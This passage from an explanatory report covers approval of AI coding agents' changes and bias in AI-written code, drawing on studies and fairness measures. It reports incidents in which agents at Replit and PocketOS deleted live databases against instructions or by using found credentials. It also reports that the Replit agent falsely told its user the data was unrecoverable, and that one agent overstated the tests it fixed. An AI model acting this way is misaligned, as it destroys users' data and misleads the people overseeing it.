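The reviewer's skill doesn't affect the decision for the text correction or the payments change. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 50 cents on the text correction, and one who caught just 1% of faults would still save $40 on the payments change. Skill does matter for changes in between. With a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, a reviewer who catches 30% of faults saves $30, but one who catches 20% saves only $20, which is too little to justify the review.

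The same arithmetic gives a dollar estimate of the harm Brandwine worries about. If a day of approving text corrections lowers a reviewer's catch rate on payments changes from 30% to 20%, each payments review saves $400 less. An unnecessary review can therefore cost the team much more than the $25 it pays for it.

Staged release reduces the possible loss. Suppose the team releases the payments change to 1% of customers first, and a fault affecting only them would cost $2,000. If the trial were certain to expose any fault, reviewing the code beforehand would save only $12, and the team could skip the review. But if the trial had a 90% chance of exposing a fault, and a missed fault would cost the full $200,000, the expected loss from a fault would be $21,800 and a review would save about $131. So a team needs to be very confident that a trial will expose a fault early before relying on it instead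 of a review.

These inputs are invented, and most teams would struggle to supply their own because few count the faults that reach their users. An average also doesn't show the worst case. A large retailer can absorb a $200,000 loss that would close a small company, so the small company may sensibly pay for reviews that, by the formula, cost more than they save.

### Why the formula fails for unfair treatment

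If the employer applies the formula to the gap penalty, it will find no loss in its own accounts, because it fills its vacancies, its systems run normally, and the rejected applicants don't know why they were rejected. With a loss of zero, the formula gives the review no value, however likely the fault is. The employer could instead enter the expected cost of a lawsuit, but that depends on its chance of getting caught, and the applicants lose the same opportunity whether or not anyone sues.

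People also don't agree on the dollar value of a fair chance at a job. One person might enter a few hundred dollars for each rejected applicant and another a year's salary, and the formula provides no way to decide who is right. It also gives the same result whether a loss is spread at random over all applicants or concentrated on women who have taken parental leave, even though the concentration is what makes the rule unfair.

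The catch rate causes a different problem. If a developer reviewing the shortlisting code is very unlikely to question the penalty, then under the formula, that becomes a reason to skip the review. It would be better to add a reviewer who understands hiring.

For these reasons, a person should approve any change to the criteria software uses to decide how to treat people, whatever the formula's result. Some laws also require this. The formula remains useful for faults whose costs the company bears and can measure.

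### Damage before any release

An agent can do damage while it works, before its finished code reaches the approval step. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted the live database of an app it was helping to build. The app belonged to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, and the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

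The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). He would have lost the data if he had believed the agent, so a team needs to check its backups without relying on the agent that caused the damage.

Lemkin's instructions already required human approval, but nothing enforced them. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so an agent working on a draft could alter what customers saw. The company responded by separating development data from live data, restricting the agent to the development database by default and making earlier versions easier to restore. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

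Separating the live system from a test copy isn't enough if the agent can obtain a key to both. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry). A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials during a routine task in the test (staging) environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

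The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway, its hosting company, recovered the data about two days later. Its founder spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. But it had found an access token on the user's machine, and Railway's system accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a person, as Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog.

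Code review could not have prevented either deletion, because neither agent submitted its deletion for review. Limited permissions would have prevented both. Brandwine reports much better results from explaining to an agent why an action would cause an outage than from simply forbidding it, so a better explanation might have helped here. Limiting access is still safer, because an agent with no access to live data cannot delete it even if it ignores every instruction.

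Rollback limits the damage when permissions fail. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to all deletions, according to Tom's Hardware. Unlike live monitoring, this window does not require anyone to be watching during the nine seconds, as long as somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours.

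### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that, after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both the report and Amazon's denial that it requires this. Amazon also said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, so the sign-off rule is not an established fact.

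Amazon does seem to have tightened approvals, but based on a system's importance. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before making a change, and to use an internal tool for documentation and approval. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, called this "controlled friction". The two accounts are compatible, since a rule for critical systems can cover every change to them, with or without AI.

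AI's role in the outages is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages, and that a reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted from the later one. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. A rule requiring sign-off only for AI-written code would presumably have missed that incident, so it seems better to base approval on how important the system is than on whether AI wrote the code.

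NDTV reports that one of the outages, on 2 March, led to 120,000 lost orders, and another, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million. The internal documents attribute the larger outage to a change that someone deployed without using the formal documentation and approval process. If that is right, the outage happened partly because Amazon didn't enforce a rule it already had. An approver might still have missed the fault, but a system that blocked unapproved changes would have given one the chance to find it.

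Amazon had already tightened a different control after a brief outage in December 2025, by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The outage affected a single tool for tracking cloud costs. GeekWire describes a similar dispute over whether an AI coding tool was to blame, and Amazon attributed the outage to misconfigured access controls.

### Who approves, and on what evidence

A change's author should not also approve it, because an author who has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again when checking the result. Kang's framework forbids an agent to approve the deployment of its own code and uses a separate agent to test it. Since agents that run on the same model may share its blind spots, Scott Logic recommends using AI reviewers to filter out routine errors before a person looks, but never as the final approver. Requiring a person's approval seems stricter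 than necessary for the spelling correction, since even a perfect human reviewer would prevent almost no harm.

When a person approves a change, the record should name them. At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, so the log shows that an agent acted on behalf of a particular engineer. Brandwine says that if an agent's script causes an outage, the engineer who deployed the agent is still responsible. This gives engineers a reason to be careful about what they let agents do, but they may still lack the time or knowledge to judge a change. Hembree also relays IBM's warning that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't really control.

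Requiring written reasons makes it harder to approve a change without thinking. An approver of the shortlisting function can write "scoring looks fine" without noticing the penalty for gaps. If the form requires an explanation of why each scoring rule is relevant to the job, the approver has to find the penalty and justify it. An investigator can also examine the written reasons later, when the approver may have left the company or forgotten the decision.

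A person approving a change relies on what the coding agent hands over. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested whether explicit requirements improve what agents hand over. Coding agents did ten small tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a missing test, in a program built for the study. In some runs they received an ordinary request like one a competent colleague might write, and in others a "contract" that set out the objective, the files they could change, the tests to run and the evidence to return. Three AI reviewers then rated each result without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

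All 64 runs passed hidden tests and stayed within their permitted files, so the contract did not affect correctness. The agents' reports were much more complete with a contract. With an ordinary request, agents listed the changed files with reasons in 7% of runs and never stated known limitations. With a contract, they listed the files with reasons in 93% of runs and stated limitations in 80%. The reviewers' average rating of the evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of five, improving in 22 of 30 matched pairs and falling in none. The contract increased the text the agents processed by 13% and their running time by 38%, from about 33 seconds to 45.

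Agents described the remaining risks or supplied a checklist for the reviewer only when the instructions required it, and they supplied both in all four runs that required both. A team can therefore get this information with very little effort by requiring it in the instructions.

It is still unknown whether a fuller report helps people make better decisions. The reviewers were models from the same family as the agents, and all the work was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether better reports make bad work easier to reject. A fuller report can also contain errors. One agent wrote that it had fixed four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers didn't flag the mistake. An approver should be able to rerun the tests and compare the list of changed files with the code, especially since the experiments on AI-written fixes suggest people favour a clear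 explanation.

For software that makes decisions about people, it would also help if the agent listed every choice it made that nobody had asked for. For the shortlisting function, the list should include the three-point penalty and the six-month limit that triggers it, so that a recruiter could question both without reading code. Schmalbach did not test such a list, and the agent could omit the penalty if it did not recognise it as a choice. This is most likely when similar rules are common in the code it learned from.

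## How does bias get into code that AI writes, and what removes it?

The penalty for employment gaps is hard to spot because it never mentions sex, but other generated rules are much more blatant. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether someone is suitable for journalism. A language model wrote the function from a description of a person's attributes, including gender, religion, university major and communication skills, and a neutral request to select suitable people. The function accepts anyone who majored in journalism and is not transgender.

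Code bias is program logic that treats two people differently when they differ only in a protected attribute. If f is the program, p is the protected attribute and n is everything else about a person, the program is biased when f(n, p) ≠ f(n, p′) for some pair of values p and p′.

A metamorphic test can detect bias in code by changing one input and checking that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The tester doesn't need to know who would make a good journalist, only that gender shouldn't affect the answer. Solar, a testing tool from the same research group, writes such tests automatically. For the journalism function, it creates profiles that are identical except for gender, runs the function on each and compares the answers.

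| Gender | Major | Passes the gender condition? | Passes the major condition? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Journalism | Yes | Yes | Suitable |
| Male | Journalism | Yes | Yes | Suitable |
| Transgender | Journalism | No | Yes | Not suitable |

The answers differ, so the test fails and the program counts as biased. The other attributes have to be chosen carefully, because if all three people had majored in communication, the function would have rejected all of them and the test would have passed.

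The Code Bias Score turns the test results into a rate for a whole model:

Code Bias Score = (biased programs ÷ runnable programs) × 100

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Five don't run and 38 of the other 95 are biased, so its score is 40%. A program counts once whether it discriminates on one attribute or several, and the score doesn't reflect how many people the program would affect.

### How often models write biased programs

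Rabbi and colleagues measured bias in AI-written code with SocialBias-Bench, a set of 343 small programming tasks such as deciding who gets a licence, a university award or a social benefit. Each task gives the model both protected attributes and relevant ones, such as income or grades. The researchers treat seven attributes as protected: race, age, gender, religion, marital status, education and employment status. Four models wrote five programs for each task. The table gives their overall Code Bias Scores and the scores for five of the attributes.

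| Model | Overall | Gender | Race | Age | Education | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58% | 20.93% | 19.42% | 31.25% | 34.64% | 33.24% |
| Codechat-bison | 40.06% | 14.69% | 10.44% | 21.81% | 11.55% | 10.44% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 5.25% | 4.31% | 14.69% | 17.84% | 22.74% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34% | 10.90% | 7.81% | 10.50% | 13.94% | 17.49% |

All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, so these rates don't describe the models developers use in December 2026. They also don't describe everyday programming, because every task in the benchmark involves a decision about a person and makes protected attributes available to the model.

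Rabbi and colleagues argue that the bias comes from what each model learned in training. Given the same tasks, the models favoured different groups, so the tasks alone can't explain the bias. On race, for example, GPT-3.5's biased programs tended to favour Black people and codechat-bison's tended to favour white people. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When they lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes a model choose its most probable output more often, CodeLlama's bias score rose from 28.50% to 65.19%. They conclude that the most probable code is also the most stereotyped. But codechat-bison's score fell from 40.06% to 19.36% under the same change, so this can't be true of every model.

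The wording of the prompt also affects how often the code is biased. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o write functions that judge an applicant's credit risk from nine attributes. They counted a function as biased if changing the protected attribute altered the outcome for more than 10% of the people in a dataset. When the prompt told the model to use all nine attributes, 62% of the functions were biased by sex, compared with 21% when the prompt let it choose the essential ones. A developer can introduce bias just by giving an agent every column in a database and telling it to use them.

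### When age, education and employment status are proper grounds

Some decisions have to depend on age, education or employment status. A driving licence has a minimum age, surgeons need medical degrees, and unemployment benefits are for people without a job. SocialBias-Bench lists age among the relevant attributes for licences, education for occupations and employee status for social benefits. Rejecting a job applicant for being unemployed is much harder to justify. Whether an attribute is fair to use depends on the decision, so a single list of protected attributes for all tasks will probably count some reasonable rules as bias.

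This considerably affects some of the scores. Claude 3 Haiku scored 5.25% for gender, 4.31% for race, 5.48% for religion and 9.21% for marital status. Even if no program discriminated on more than one of these, together they could account for at most 24.25 points of its overall 36.33%. The other 12 points, a third of the score, must come from programs biased only by age, education or employment status. GPT-3.5 would do badly on any list, since a fifth of its programs treated people differently by gender.

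### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to ask for fairness in the prompt. Rabbi and colleagues told the models to think step by step and added, "Consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness." GPT-3.5's score rose from 60.58% to 72.65%, and codechat-bison's from 40.06% to 55.51%, but CodeLlama's fell slightly, from 28.34% to 25.72%. A longer prompt, which also told the model that it was a fair and impartial developer, raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 36.33% to 48.78%. The paper reports almost no change for Claude 3 Haiku with the shorter prompt, but those figures may be a copying error, because they are identical for every attribute to a baseline run elsewhere in the paper.

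The researchers think step-by-step reasoning brings out a model's stereotypes. A request for fairness may also draw attention to gender and race, leading the model to write rules about them. A rule that gives extra points to a disadvantaged group also counts as code bias, even if it is meant to help.

Fairness instructions also failed when several agents shared the work. In one arrangement, four GPT-3.5 agents worked in sequence as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. Without any fairness instruction, the Code Bias Score was 24.49% (about 72 biased programs). When every agent's instructions included the sentence "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias," it was 31.06% (about 91). Rabbi and colleagues suggest that when every agent is responsible for fairness, none of them deals with it. However, each score comes from a single run with just over 290 runnable programs,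 and chance could explain a difference of this size.

The requirements engineer seems to have made more difference than any instruction. The score was 20.78% without the tester and 36.97% with neither the tester nor the requirements engineer. The requirements engineer writes down what the decision should depend on before any code is written, so the developer agent has fewer gaps to fill. However, only 62% of programs ran when both agents were removed, compared with 74% when only the tester was removed, so the two scores cover rather different sets of programs.

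Chen and colleagues found that a more specific prompt worked far better. They explained to GPT-4o what a protected attribute is, named one (such as sex) and asked which attributes the task needed. The Code Bias Score fell to zero in all nine combinations of dataset and attribute, including age in an income-prediction task, where it had started at 99%.

A prompt that left the model to choose which attributes to avoid was less reliable. In the same income task, it cut the score for sex from 78% to 5% but the score for age only from 99% to 89%. GPT-4o apparently treated sex as an attribute to avoid, but usually not age. A team that wants fair code should therefore name the attributes to avoid.

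The study tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and another model identified in the results only as "Gemini". Before any remedy was applied, both showed similar bias. When Gemini was free to choose the attributes, 32% of its credit functions were biased by sex.

### An agent that only checks for fairness

Rabbi and colleagues then built the Fairness Monitor Agent, a group of agents that can be added to an existing coding system. An ordinary analyst agent first turns the request into a requirements document. Before any code is written, a fairness analyst sorts the available attributes into required and restricted ones. Any attribute the task doesn't explicitly call for is restricted. In the journalism task, major and communication skills would be required, while gender and religion would be restricted.

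The default is strict because if the analyst wrongly permits a protected attribute, the program may run perfectly and nobody will notice the error. Wrongly restricting a relevant attribute causes the program to make mistakes that a later check can find.

A developer agent then writes the function from the requirements and the list. One reviewer checks whether the code works, and a repair agent fixes any faults. A fairness reviewer then checks the code for conditions that use a restricted attribute or leave out a required one. It describes each fault but doesn't edit the code. A fairness repairer rewrites the whole function, which goes back to the first reviewer in case the rewrite broke something. The cycle runs up to three times. None of these agents receives Solar's test results, so a team could use the method without such tests.

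With GPT-3.5 in every role, the Code Bias Score fell from 48.40% before review to 27.99%, then 21.87%, and finally 16.91%. The number of biased programs dropped from 166 to 58 out of 343, a reduction of 65.1%. The developer agent already had the fairness analyst's list when it wrote the first versions, so the 65.1% measures what review and repair added. Rabbi and colleagues credit the list with keeping the starting score below GPT-3.5's usual 60%, but a lone developer agent in their earlier experiment scored 35.95% without a list, so the starting score evidently depends a good deal on the rest of the setup.

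Correctness rose from 75.80% to 83.97% over the same three rounds, but part of that rise is the fall in bias counted again. Correctness here means that a program uses the attributes it should and leaves out those it shouldn't, not that its decisions are right. On the four attributes named in the journalism example, the function scores 50% because it correctly uses major and ignores religion, but wrongly uses gender and ignores communication skills. Deleting the gender condition raises the score to 75%, although the function is no better at identifying who has communication skills.

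The repairs reduced bias by gender, race, religion and marital status to below 0.6% each. Employment status was involved in 57 of the 58 programs that were still biased. The researchers found that the fairness reviewer tends to accept employment status when it appears beside income, because the two are related in real life. They count this as a failure, but the reviewer may well be right when a social benefit depends on having no job.

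### Does reasoning make code fairer?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested whether this affects bias in nine small open models (7 to 32 billion parameters). They used FairCoder, a benchmark with tasks in hiring, college admission and medical treatment. Each prompt shows the model an unbiased example function and asks it to complete a similar one. The researchers added "Let's think step-by-step!" to get ordinary models to reason, while the reasoning models did so by default. None of these prompts mentioned fairness.

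FairCoder's detector checks the code, without running it, for rules that give one group more points than another. With reasoning, the average share of programs containing such a rule fell from 0.64 to 0.40. It fell in all three areas but stayed highest in medical treatment, at 0.54. Average code quality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59, as measured by PyLint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. Results varied widely between models.

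| Model | Bias rate without reasoning | Bias rate with reasoning | Quality without reasoning | Quality with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

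Bias fell most in the models whose code got much worse. In these models, the first four in the table, the average bias rate dropped from about 0.68 to 0.2. In the other five, whose quality improved or changed only a little, it dropped from 0.61 to 0.56. FairCoder's rate covers all programs, including broken ones, and a function that stops before it scores anybody contains no biased rule. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from broken code. Counting only programs that run, as the Code Bias Score does, would help show whether it does. Sun and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the models concentrated on demographic questions at the expense of the program.

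The researchers also used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the reasoning itself was biased. Its judgements matched human ones in 82% of a sample. Biased reasoning led to biased code much more often than unbiased reasoning did, but a stated intention to be fair did not guarantee fair code. In a task about choosing people for a teacher-training programme, one model reasoned that it should be careful not to disadvantage any group, then wrote a rule that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority.

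### Why the studies disagree

Sun and colleagues also tested explicit fairness prompts, which lowered bias. Across five models, a prompt with examples cut the average bias rate from 0.56 to 0.20, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning cut it to 0.19. Quality usually fell too, but Qwen3 14B's bias rate fell from 0.59 to 0.10 with no loss of quality, so broken code can't explain that result. This conflicts with the finding that fairness prompts often raise bias, though several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

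| | Rabbi and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four from 2023 and early 2024 | Nine small open models, some with built-in reasoning | GPT-4o and Gemini |
| Request | A description of a person, with no example | An unbiased example function to follow | A list of columns from a real dataset |
| How they detect bias | Run the program on people who differ in one attribute | Read the code for unequal points | Run the program on real records and change one attribute |
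| What counts as bias | Any difference in the answers | Any difference in points | A changed outcome for more than 10% of people |

The detection methods can give different results for the same program. Suppose a function gives men one extra point out of 100 and accepts anyone with 50 or more. FairCoder's detector would flag it as biased because the points are unequal. Solar would flag it only if one of its test cases had 49 points before the extra one. Chen and colleagues would count it as unbiased unless more than a tenth of the people in their dataset were that close to the threshold.

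The prompts may matter even more. A general request to be fair leaves the meaning of fairness open, while an unbiased example shows the model what to do. No study varied the model, the prompt and the detector one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Still, the results consistently show that telling a model which attributes to use works better than asking it in general terms to be fair.

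### Repairing the reasoning before the code

Since biased reasoning often leads to biased code, Sun and colleagues built a tool called ProbeDebias that tries to correct the reasoning first. It adds a fixed sentence to the end of a model's reasoning: "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes." It then measures the probability the model assigns to that sentence, which should be high if the reasoning was biased.

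The measure is the average of −ln(p) over the sentence's tokens (words or parts of words), where p is the probability that the model gave each token. For example, with an invented threshold of 1.5, the tool would flag the reasoning if every token had a probability of 0.5, which gives 0.69, and accept it if every token had a probability of 0.1, which gives 2.30. The researchers set the real threshold from labelled examples. They also trained a small add-on to the model so that biased and unbiased reasoning would produce clearly different results.

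When ProbeDebias flags reasoning, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, shortens it and removes any step that adjusts the decision for a protected attribute. The original model then writes the code from the corrected reasoning. On FairCoder tasks, this reduced the average bias rate of five models from 0.56 to 0.09 and left quality almost unchanged, at 0.76 compared with 0.77.

In a separate test on one model, shortening the flagged reasoning without any instruction to remove bias cut the bias rate by about half, from 0.584 to 0.299. Part of the benefit may simply come from having a more capable model rewrite the reasoning.

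ProbeDebias did much less well outside FairCoder, the benchmark it was trained on. It was also tested on 32 tasks from Solar's collection, which included attributes that FairCoder lacks, such as religion and marital status. There, the share of biased programs fell only from 60.0% to 54.4% (from 192 to 174 out of 320). A team considering the tool because of its FairCoder result would need to test it on its own software first, because the improvement there could be much smaller.

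### When the program learns its own rules

An employer may want software that learns from records of past employees instead of following hand-written rules. A coding agent would then write a machine-learning pipeline, a program that prepares data and trains a model to make predictions. The most important choice for fairness may be which columns the model can learn from, and this is much easier to overlook than a condition that excludes transgender people.

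In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models tasks based on seven datasets, covering subjects such as credit, employment and criminal reoffending. The models used protected attributes as inputs in 87.7% of cases when they wrote machine-learning pipelines and in 59.2% when they wrote explicit if-statements. The pipelines used more of these attributes than the if-statements did, even when prompts told the models to avoid them.

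The language models were selective about which columns they used. The researchers had added irrelevant attributes, such as a person's favourite colour, and Llama 3.3 70B used only 11.0% of these but 89.1% of the protected ones. A plausible reason is that sex and race, unlike favourite colour, often help to predict outcomes in historical data, in part because of past discrimination. Programmers who want the most accurate prediction might include sex and race for the same reason, and the models learned from programmers' code.

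The 87.7% measures risk, because it is based on which inputs a pipeline uses and not on whether the trained model treats people differently. A model could in principle learn to give race no weight. But when Bui and colleagues checked a sample of the pipelines by hand, every one used the protected attributes as ordinary inputs, with no step to correct for unfairness.

The ten models included GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, so this test is more recent than those on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. GPT-5 Mini is still well behind the leading models of December 2026. Better programming ability alone may not fix the problem, since a pipeline can be technically excellent and still use race.

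### Does the code depend on who asks for it?

Bias could also affect the developers who use these tools. Some coding assistants remember facts about their users, and a model might write worse code for someone it takes to be inexperienced or foreign. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, using 1,055 programming puzzles that had nothing to do with people. They varied the developer's nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and seniority (junior or senior), and compared the 18 combinations with a neutral prompt. Two models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, produced over 35,000 programs.

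Gemini solved 67.58% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and an average of 66.04% with the 18 prompts that described a developer. All 18 did slightly worse than the neutral prompt. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only for the junior, non-binary Indian developer, at 63.98%. Gemini solved 78 puzzles only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with that description. Since the researchers compared every description with the same single neutral run, an unusually good neutral run would make all 18 look worse.

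GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, did better with a description, solving an average of 41.20% of the puzzles, compared with 36.68% with the neutral prompt. All 18 gains were statistically significant. But many of its answers ran out of space before they were complete: 275 with the neutral prompt and an average of about 203 with each description. The reported percentages fit whole numbers of puzzles out of 1,055, which implies that unfinished answers counted as failures. Among finished answers only, the success rates would be about 50% with the neutral prompt and 51% with a description. This comparison is rough because most of the unfinished answers were to hard puzzles, but it suggests that the gain came mainly from finishing more answers.

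The descriptions had a clearer effect on how Gemini's code was written. Gupta and colleagues measured this with a maintainability index, which uses a program's length and complexity to estimate how easy it is to change. The average score was 75.59 with the neutral prompt, 2 to 4 points lower with descriptions of senior developers, and 5 to 10 points lower with descriptions of junior developers. The paper's abstract calls the effects on maintainability negligible, but the paper's detailed results classify all nine effects of the junior descriptions as medium or large. GPT-OSS-120B's scores did not differ significantly.

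A lower index doesn't necessarily mean junior developers got worse help. Gemini often greeted users in their supposed language and sometimes wrote comments in it, and extra text can affect the index. A beginner might also prefer a longer program with simpler steps. The researchers tried five ways of presenting the developer's background and chose the one that produced the most references to identity, so an assistant with a few stored facts about its user would probably show smaller effects.

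*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026), a small pilot study, compared code that women and men had produced with AI help. It found no significant difference in correctness or quality, but AI reviewers approved the women's code more often on average. The gap was statistically significant for only one of four providers, whose reviewers approved 52.6% of women's submissions and 36.2% of men's. The paper reports 429 reviews of women's code and 638 of men's, yet one of its tables lists more submissions from women than from men. The labels in that table may be reversed, so a larger study needs to confirm even the direction of the gap.

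## What can a fairness test show about a program, and what does it leave out?

The shortlisting function would pass the kind of metamorphic test that the journalism function failed. Changing an applicant's sex never changes the score, because the function doesn't use sex as an input. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all with six years' experience, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women have had an employment gap long enough to keep them off the shortlist. The function shortlists 90 men and 60 women. All 200 cases pass the test, even though women reach a recruiter at two-thirds the rate of men.

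A tester has to compare the outcomes of whole groups to find the disparity. Several reasonable methods can be used for this, and they often give conflicting results.

### Why deleting a protected attribute is not enough

The employer can't solve the problem by deleting sex from its data, since the function never used it. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, point out that names, places and even word choice can also reveal who someone is. Schools can too, and a recruiting tool that Amazon developed discriminated against graduates of women's colleges. Wilson and Caliskan doubt that anyone could remove every such clue from a résumé, and they think trying would sometimes be a mistake, because the same details often describe relevant achievements.

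Testing one attribute at a time can mislead too. Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with Black men, Black women, white men or white women on 554 résumés and had three open language models match them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, which gave 27 tests. The models favoured men's names in 51.9% of the tests and women's in 11.1%. Among names associated with Black people, however, they favoured women's names in about two-thirds of the tests, and they favoured white men's names over Black men's in every test. An employer that tested only for sex would have concluded that men had the advantage and missed that Black men did worst.

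### Three measures and the complaints they answer

Researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness measures, according to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Three matter most here. In the formulas, P means probability, the vertical bar means "given that", and A and B are two groups of applicants.

- Equal selection rates: P(selected | A) = P(selected | B). This answers the complaint that people from one group seldom get through.
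- Equal error rates: P(rejected | qualified, A) = P(rejected | qualified, B), and P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B). This answers the complaint of a qualified applicant who was more likely to be rejected than an equally qualified applicant from the other group. The two rates are the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.
- Equal predictive value: P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B). This answers the complaint that selection means less for one group than for another, which gives a recruiter a reason to discount it.

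The measures also need different data. An employer can calculate selection rates from its decisions and each applicant's group. To calculate predictive value, it has to know how well the selected people do the job, which it learns at best for those it hires. Error rates are even harder to calculate, because the employer would need to know how many of the people it rejected could have done the job, which it could find out only by hiring some of them.

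### How the measures conflict

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in A and 20 in B. A program accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It selects 50 people from A, 40 of them qualified, and 32 from B, 16 of them qualified. The program's error rates are the same for both groups, but 80% of the people it selects from A are qualified, compared with 50% from B. The selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the most favoured group's rate, is 32% ÷ 50%, or 0.64.

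The table compares this program with two others that equalise something else. In each cell, the figure for A comes first.

| What is equal | People selected | Selection-rate ratio | Selected people who are qualified | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 50 and 32 | 0.64 | 80% and 50% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Predictive value | 50 and 20 | 0.40 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 5% |
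| Selection rates and predictive value | 20 and 20 | 1.00 | 80% and 80% | 68% and 20% | 8% and 5% |

Every row gives someone a reasonable complaint. Equalising predictive value worsens the selection-rate ratio and makes an unqualified applicant from A four times as likely to be selected as one from B. The program in the last row satisfies two of the three measures, but it does so by rejecting 34 of the 50 qualified people in A.

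Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no amount of better engineering removes this conflict in general. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV the predictive value. The program correctly selects a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group and wrongly selects (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong selections to correct ones must equal (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, and rearranging gives:

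FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Group A's false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B to have the same predictive value and false-negative rate, its false-positive rate has to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. When p differs between groups, at least one of the predictive value, false-negative rate and false-positive rate normally has to differ too.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of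 white defendants had reoffended. ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the figures, which is possible when reoffending rates differ this much between groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition is calibration, which means that within each group, 70% of the people who receive a score of 0.7 should turn out to be qualified. The other two conditions are that qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the same limit would apply if a human panel replaced the program.

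Yes-or-no decisions allow slightly more exceptions than the two given in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which are equal base rates and a perfect classifier. A program that accepted 80% of qualified people and no unqualified ones would have equal error rates and equal predictive value in both groups, despite its mistakes. It would still select 40 people from A and 16 from B.

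### How much the conflict matters in practice

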